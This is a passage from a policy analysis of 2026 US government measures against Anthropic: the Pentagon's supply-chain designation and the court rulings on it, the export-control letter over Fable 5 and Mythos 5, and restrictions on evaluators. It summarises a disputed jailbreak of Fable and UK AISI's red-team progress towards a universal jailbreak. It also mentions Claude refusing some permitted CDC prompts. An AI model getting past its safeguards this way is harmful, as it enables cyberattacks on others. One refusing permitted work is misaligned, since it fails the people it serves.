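In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons (Amodei, 2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements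 and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

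Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They are not strictly incompatible, since a military can depend on a product and distrust its maker, but it is harder to see why it would then choose to lose the product.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

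### Judge Lin's ruling

The Pentagon had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin heard the San Francisco case, which covered Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. Lin relied on officials' own words to assess motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because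 Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It said it would have reached the same assessment after a silent refusal. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Hegseth raised the possibility of a designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute.

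Lin also found that the government's technical case had failed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. Government lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version first and decides when to install it. She also noted that the National Security Agency had reportedly started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

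Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to hear Anthropic before designating it, and that Hegseth had not considered milder measures, although the statute required him to. The government conceded that he had no statutory authority to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, so it did not have to buy Claude.

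### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic's other lawsuit challenged an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review these exclusions. In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, they reached this decision by weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

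On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this does not require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it decides through training how each new version will behave, and the Pentagon cannot use an old version for ever.

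The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to wait until after the exclusion to hear Anthropic's response. Any breach of the statute's own notice rules made no difference, because Anthropic had since seen the reasons, replied to them and lost.

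Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" must mean something subversive and deceptive, because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need to know a tool will work on every lawful mission, and nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden behaviour. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, even if it never intends sabotage.

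Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its conditions openly, which is the opposite of sabotage, and that a customer who disliked them could buy elsewhere. The majority's reading is also hard to limit, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a narrower threat. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

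### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under differently worded laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, but that those conclusions did not control a case under the broader 2018 law.

| | Section 3252 designation | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
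| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a hearing | Before the decision | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot rely on § 3252 or enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. The effects may still spread beyond defence work. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

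The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which the difference in the statutes' wording does not explain. On speech, the D.C. Circuit mainly addressed Anthropic's support for regulating AI, while Lin's evidence concerned the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because Michael's memo listed that criticism among the reasons for distrust.

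On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit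 ruled.

### "Any lawful use" and NSPM-11

An "any lawful use" clause stops a supplier from prohibiting any use that the law allows. It is a contract term, so a company can formally refuse it and lose the sale. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a refusal can also lead to an exclusion that covers other companies' defence contracts, which makes the term work much more like an order.

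The clause does not itself change the model. Claude's training might still lead it to refuse a task that the contract allows. This happened in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A government customer can therefore get a less restricted model through normal product support, without a legal order.

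In June 2026 Trump extended this approach to all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not contain the words "any lawful use". Its stated aim is a supply chain that nobody can cut off during a conflict.

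Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and for sharing information about threats, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely saw the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Breaking Defense, a military news site, pointed out that the exceptions allow the National Security Agency to keep using Mythos.

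The memorandum binds agencies, not companies, and requires military and intelligence use of AI to respect the Constitution and privacy law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this requirement "lip service". The memorandum partly supports that view, because it leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders cannot know everything it requires.

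The rule on changes could slow safety fixes. If an evaluator found a dangerous flaw in Claude, Anthropic could correct the commercial version at once, but would need the government's approval to make a material change to a version that US forces depend on. The two versions already differ. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has a monitor that only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Published tests of the commercial version are therefore weak evidence about Claude Gov.

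### Whether a critic is safe

Anthropic stayed in business after criticising the Pentagon. Lin's injunction came within a month, and the government's lawyers later cited reports that the company's revenue had grown in the meantime. But although Anthropic could afford two lawsuits against the government, it still faced serious losses. It estimated the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

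The two rulings give other companies only partial reassurance. Both courts accept that a company may publicly criticise the government's plans for AI. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, a company that also refuses a contract term has much less protection, because the Pentagon can cite the refusal as its reason. Safety disputes often involve both criticism and refusal, since a developer that thinks a use is dangerous will usually say so and decline to allow it.

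The court record is consistent with RUSI's account that other developers stayed quiet. The D.C. Circuit lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google "in their personal capacities" and from several trade associations, but none from a rival developer in its own name. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

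An evaluator is less exposed to these laws because it seldom sells to the Pentagon, but an order aimed at a developer could still harm it. Hegseth's boycott covered "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and the military's contractors. Accenture, which now runs an embedded evaluation programme with Anthropic, also works for the military through its US federal business. If the boycott had remained in force, Accenture would have had to choose between its defence contracts and examining Anthropic's models. The June 2026 export order also restricted who could use Anthropic's models, under a different legal authority.

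Evaluators that depend on official goodwill are in a weaker legal position than Anthropic was. The First Amendment gives government contractors some protection if an agency ends a contract because of their speech. The due process claim that Anthropic won before Lin required both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right, in its case the right to compete for government work. An evaluator that loses informal access to officials, classified briefings or a joint testing project would struggle to show either a cancelled contract or a lost right. It would also have to prove that it lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic could prove motive because officials had announced theirs on social media, but an evaluator has no such evidence when an official just stops returning its calls.

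## Export control letters and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export control law lets the US Commerce Department decide which foreigners, including those inside the United States, may receive American technology. The department can apply the law to a single company by letter, without a hearing or a public rule. It first used such a letter to control AI models in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

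### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Most exports need no licence. When one is needed, the company must apply before it sends the item abroad, and officials have up to 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

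Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, a California company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India under the rule. The term "foreign person" includes foreign companies and governments but excludes US citizens and permanent residents.

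Commerce usually publishes a rule to tell industry what needs a licence. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a broader restriction. The government keeps the letters private, but a recipient can disclose one, as the chipmaker Nvidia did to its investors in 2022.

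The Act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company therefore cannot argue that a decision was arbitrary or badly reasoned, though it can still ask a court to rule that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a public version of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations since April. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, remained available only to approved partners.

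The US government had access to Fable before the public did. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that US officials, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

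Another company, reportedly Amazon, then told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to a foreign person anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

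Lutnick may have intended that result. When Amodei told him that the ban meant Anthropic could not make the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a reporter's post reproduced in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*.

Anthropic announced the order that evening, but the public did not see the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Outside lawyers spent the first few days guessing which legal power Commerce had used. Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

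On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5's customers began to regain access the next day.

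Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The company also added safeguards that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a weaker model. The commitment on future releases outlasted the order, and Lutnick did not explain in his letter of 26 June what that commitment would involve. In August, five senators complained that the two sides had negotiated the settlement out of public view.

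### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no technical details. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises a fuller defence from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, which gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused.

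Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that the same standard would therefore stop almost every new release.

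The public cannot settle this dispute, because neither the government nor Anthropic has published the report behind it. The best independent evidence, from UK AISI, gives the government some support. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), within hours they had a method that worked on single questions, and after two more days they could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was still accurate, but AISI had come closer to one than the company's statement suggested. It is unclear whether the British finding influenced Commerce.

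The nationality ban is harder to defend. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, so barring foreigners would not have fixed the flaw. The order makes more sense if officials wanted the whole model offline and export law was the fastest way to do it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a deeper disagreement about when a model should face controls. One test is whether the model lets an adversary do something that existing models do not. Anthropic's defence relies on this test, which spares American companies from restrictions that achieve little. The other, stricter test is whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The argument for it is that a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But nearly every leading model has some sensitive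 ability, so this test could let officials restrict almost any of them. The government has not said which test it applied.

### OpenAI's limited release without an order

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary process in which developers would share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this process into a licensing regime. But according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said at the end of June that the process did not yet exist.

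The White House nevertheless asked OpenAI to limit the release. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI released it to about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) states that the government approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* uses milder language, saying that the company limited the release at the government's request and "shared" the partners' participation with officials. If officials could veto a partner, they had much the same power as a licensing authority.

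No published order required OpenAI to cooperate, so this does not meet the definition of compulsion. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a government request and the government made it an order the same day.

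The White House continued to describe its role as voluntary. In July, after reports that it was choosing who could use both companies' new models, an official said in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The request to OpenAI also left outsiders with less to examine than the order to Anthropic did. Lawyers could compare Lutnick's letter with the statute he cited, and a customer could sue over the letter, while people who wanted to use GPT-5.6 had only a company blog post and some anonymous briefings.

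### Is remote use of a model an export?

Customers use Fable over the internet by sending prompts to computers that Anthropic controls. They receive answers but never the model itself. Lutnick's order therefore depends on what Anthropic exports when it answers a foreign customer, and there are three possible theories.

| What counts as the export | Whom it affects | Fit with the export rules |
|---|---|---|
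| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can handle the weights | Strong |
| Individual answers | Foreigners who obtain information needed for a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Arguable |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weak |

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. A rule limited to weights would affect almost nobody except some of the company's employees.

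The second theory is based on the definition of technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool could meet that definition, and the user clearly receives it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay that appeared after Bloomberg published the letter, points out that Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He restricted the models as a whole and did not mention individual answers or name the controlled items they might help make.

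The government must therefore rely on the third theory, that foreign access to a model is itself an export or a release. The essay gives reasons to doubt this. In a rule published in 2016, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access is not a release either. A release must reveal the technology, and a Fable customer never sees the weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown adds that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on BIS's website in June.

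In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Commerce's most promising reply would be that giving a user access to a model amounts to releasing the technology if the user can extract what makes the model valuable. A competitor could do this through distillation, by asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying abilities from its models in this way. The essay responds that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable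 source code from the machine-readable version, yet the deemed export rule covers only the source code. This comparison is persuasive on the wording of the rules, though distillation may be a more practical threat than reconstructing code. That threat would still justify limits on bulk questioning more readily than a ban on every foreign user.

The two provisions that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. The first, section 4817 of the Act, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and expressly lets Commerce impose them by informing one person. This is the government's strongest textual support for using a letter. But the section applies to technologies officials have identified through a process with several agencies and public comment, so a court would want to know when they had identified these models that way. The second provision, section 744.22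 of the regulations, concerns military intelligence users in a listed group of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those users, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner.

Anthropic had another possible defence, because the rules exempt software that a company has already made widely available. This defence would be hard to reconcile with the argument about release, since Anthropic can hardly claim to have distributed the software to the public if Fable's users never receive it. A company may still make both arguments and let the court choose.

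Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, written after its release, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The later judgement is the better guide to the order as it applied to ordinary customers. Commerce had a much stronger case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights, the part of the order that most affected safety work inside Anthropic.

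Legion LegalTech, a US customer that used Fable to run its legal software and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute. It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which another statute protects from sanctions under the president's emergency economic powers.

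Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and the case appears to have produced no ruling. The government could argue that the case is moot because there is no longer a dispute for the court to resolve. Legion could reply that Commerce could send the same letter again. Until a court decides such a case, developers cannot be sure that Commerce lacks this power, and a court challenge would take longer than the 18 days this order lasted.

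### Foreign staff and foreign evaluators

From 12 to 26 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreign nationals on its staff, including safety researchers, use either model, unless they were permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The second letter removed this problem for Mythos 5 but did not cover Fable 5, the model with the disputed jailbreak, so the restriction on Fable 5 formally lasted until 30 June.

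The licence requirement also applied to UK AISI. Its testers had produced the most detailed public evidence of Fable's weaknesses, but while the order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully let them check a repair without Commerce's permission. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union similarly lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

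American evaluators also employ foreigners. Under the second letter, the listed partners could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, which does not seem to cover evaluators. An American evaluator not on the list would have had to keep its foreign staff from using the model or ask Anthropic to apply for a licence. Officials may take 90 days over an application, which would use up most of a four-month embedded evaluation.

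An order of this kind lets the Commerce Department choose who checks a model, even if that was not the order's purpose. The department can approve one evaluator and refuse another without publishing a reason. It could have good security grounds for this, since a copy of Mythos without safeguards would be valuable to a hostile government. But an evaluator that needs a licence has to satisfy officials as well as the developer before it can start work.

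The order may also discourage developers from inviting outside tests. Davies announced his team's progress towards a jailbreak three days before Commerce acted. Nobody has shown that his post contributed to the order, but other developers could reasonably notice the timing. If they think a published weakness may get a model banned, they have a reason to restrict what testers see or publish. There is no evidence so far that any developer did so in June.

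### Why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

A year earlier, UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models had looked secure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described a voluntary partnership in which both institutes could test the company's systems at various stages of development. In April 2026, UK AISI published its own tests of the first Mythos model.

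On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving UK AISI access. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a broader shift towards protectionism among American companies. Anthropic gave no public reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

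A possible reason emerged three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the government wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

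One sensible reason for a short delay is that, if a model can find flaws in hospital or power company software, the government may want those flaws fixed before more people can use it. This reason applies less to UK AISI than to most recipients, because UK AISI is a close ally's government institute that tests for these dangers. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called its exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

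Several facts connect the White House request to Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that only a set of US organisations could use it and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to domestic and international partners. In June, Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on future releases. The senior official's remark implies that the policy was already in force when Mythos 5.1 came out.

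No public document shows that Anthropic withheld the model because officials asked it to. The reports do not establish when the White House first made its request, and Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. A British government spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that in early September the institute also tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. This may mean that US officials applied the policy unevenly, or that they had finished their own tests of Astra in time for the British to follow. A government request is the most likely explanation for Anthropic's decision, but this is an inference.

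It is even less certain that the June order caused the September exclusion. Commerce had lifted its controls by then, so Anthropic could lawfully have given UK AISI the model. The company may have excluded UK AISI because it feared another letter, was keeping its June promise, or agreed that the US should test first. UK AISI had also published awkward findings about Anthropic's models during the summer, but nobody has produced evidence that this was the reason.

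*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. The White House changed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, and the next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access.

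Narayan said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A University of Surrey paper written in response to the June shutdown recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The White House request had shown that Anthropic's willingness to work with the British institute was not enough to protect the institute's access, and a guarantee between governments would address that weakness.

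## Secret standards and classified testing in the United States

In September 2026 the White House tried to control who could test new AI models first. Officials can also control what testers publish, without ordering anyone to hand over data. Testers who want to use classified information about threats must promise to keep it secret, which gives the government a say over any report that draws on it. This has mattered more since June 2026, when President Trump told agencies to build a classified test for models that are good at hacking.

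### Classification and pre-publication review

Presidents set the rules for classified information by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, only the president, the vice-president, agency heads and other officials with formal authority can decide to classify new information. They must be able to describe how disclosing it could damage national security. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as intelligence methods or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom check whether they obey this rule.

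A much larger group of people applies these decisions to new documents. Anyone with a clearance who summarises classified material must mark the summary as classified too. If an evaluator runs a classified set of hacking tasks on a model, the scores may therefore be classified, depending on the agency's instructions for that test.

Everyone who receives a clearance signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement that normally lasts for life. Signers promise never to give classified information to an unauthorised person, and to check with an official before sharing anything they are unsure is classified. The agreement covers information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. People who break it can lose their clearance and any money they earned from the disclosure, and the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for some leaks.

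People who handle the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit for review, before publication, anything they write that might draw on it. Agency reviewers either clear the draft or demand cuts. The agency commits in the agreement to answer within 30 working days, but some authors have waited far longer. An author can appeal within the agency and then sue, but judges give considerable weight to the agency's account of the danger of publication.

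The Supreme Court backed this system in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book without review. The Court awarded his profits to the government, which had not claimed that the book contained secrets. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials, who argued that the rules were vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. The security rules for federal contractors impose a similar duty on companies. A firm with a classified contract needs the government's approval to publish even unclassified information about that work.

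### When officials classify an evaluator's finding

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. If METR discovers a dangerous ability by running its own tests on a model supplied by a developer, officials cannot use the order to classify that discovery. METR could probably still publish it after sending a copy to the NSA. Officials could ask METR not to publish, but it could refuse.

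An evaluator working under a government contract has much less freedom. Suppose it finds that a model can break into the control systems of a power station. The evaluator has no authority to classify the finding, but if it believes the finding should be classified, it must protect the finding as though it already were and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. If the agency classifies the finding, the evaluator can discuss it only with people who have a clearance and a need to know. That may exclude the engineers who would have to fix the problem, or even the evaluator's own director.

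A clearance holder can challenge a decision to classify information. The agency should reply within 60 days, and if it hasn't replied after 120 days, the holder can take the challenge to a panel of officials from several agencies. The 120-day wait is about as long as Apollo's whole placement at OpenAI. The evaluator could instead publish similar findings based only on public sources, but staff who have seen the classified version would struggle to prove where a particular sentence came from. An evaluator that wants to do both classified and public work therefore has good reason to keep separate teams, even if the uncleared team repeats some of the cleared team's work.

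### Secret inventions and "born secret" information

Two older laws let the government restrict knowledge that private people create without its help. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, most of them on inventions the government had paid for.

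Anyone who knows that an invention is under a secrecy order and deliberately reveals it faces up to two years in prison. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, for an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after public protests.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government could order a developer that tried to patent a training method or a hacking tool to keep it secret. An evaluator who learned of the invention and the order would also have to keep the invention secret. But the government can issue an order only after someone applies for a patent, and a developer can avoid one by keeping the method as a trade secret. An evaluator's safety report is not a patent application, so the Act poses little threat to most oversight.

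The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is more powerful but applies to fewer subjects. It restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified that data. The restriction applies no matter who produced the data, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing a journalist's article about the hydrogen bomb, which was based on interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the law can constitutionally restrain a publisher in this way.

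An AI model might do what that journalist did, but faster. If it combined public facts into part of a weapon design, its answer could be restricted from the moment it appeared, and so could an evaluator's record of the test. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, on this kind of testing since 2024. An outside evaluator could probably say in general terms that a model had failed, but not publish the transcript. The government might even argue that a model's weights are restricted because the model can produce such answers, but no court has considered this. The Act does not cover hacking, biology or models escaping human control, which make up most of what evaluators study.

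### Executive Order 14409

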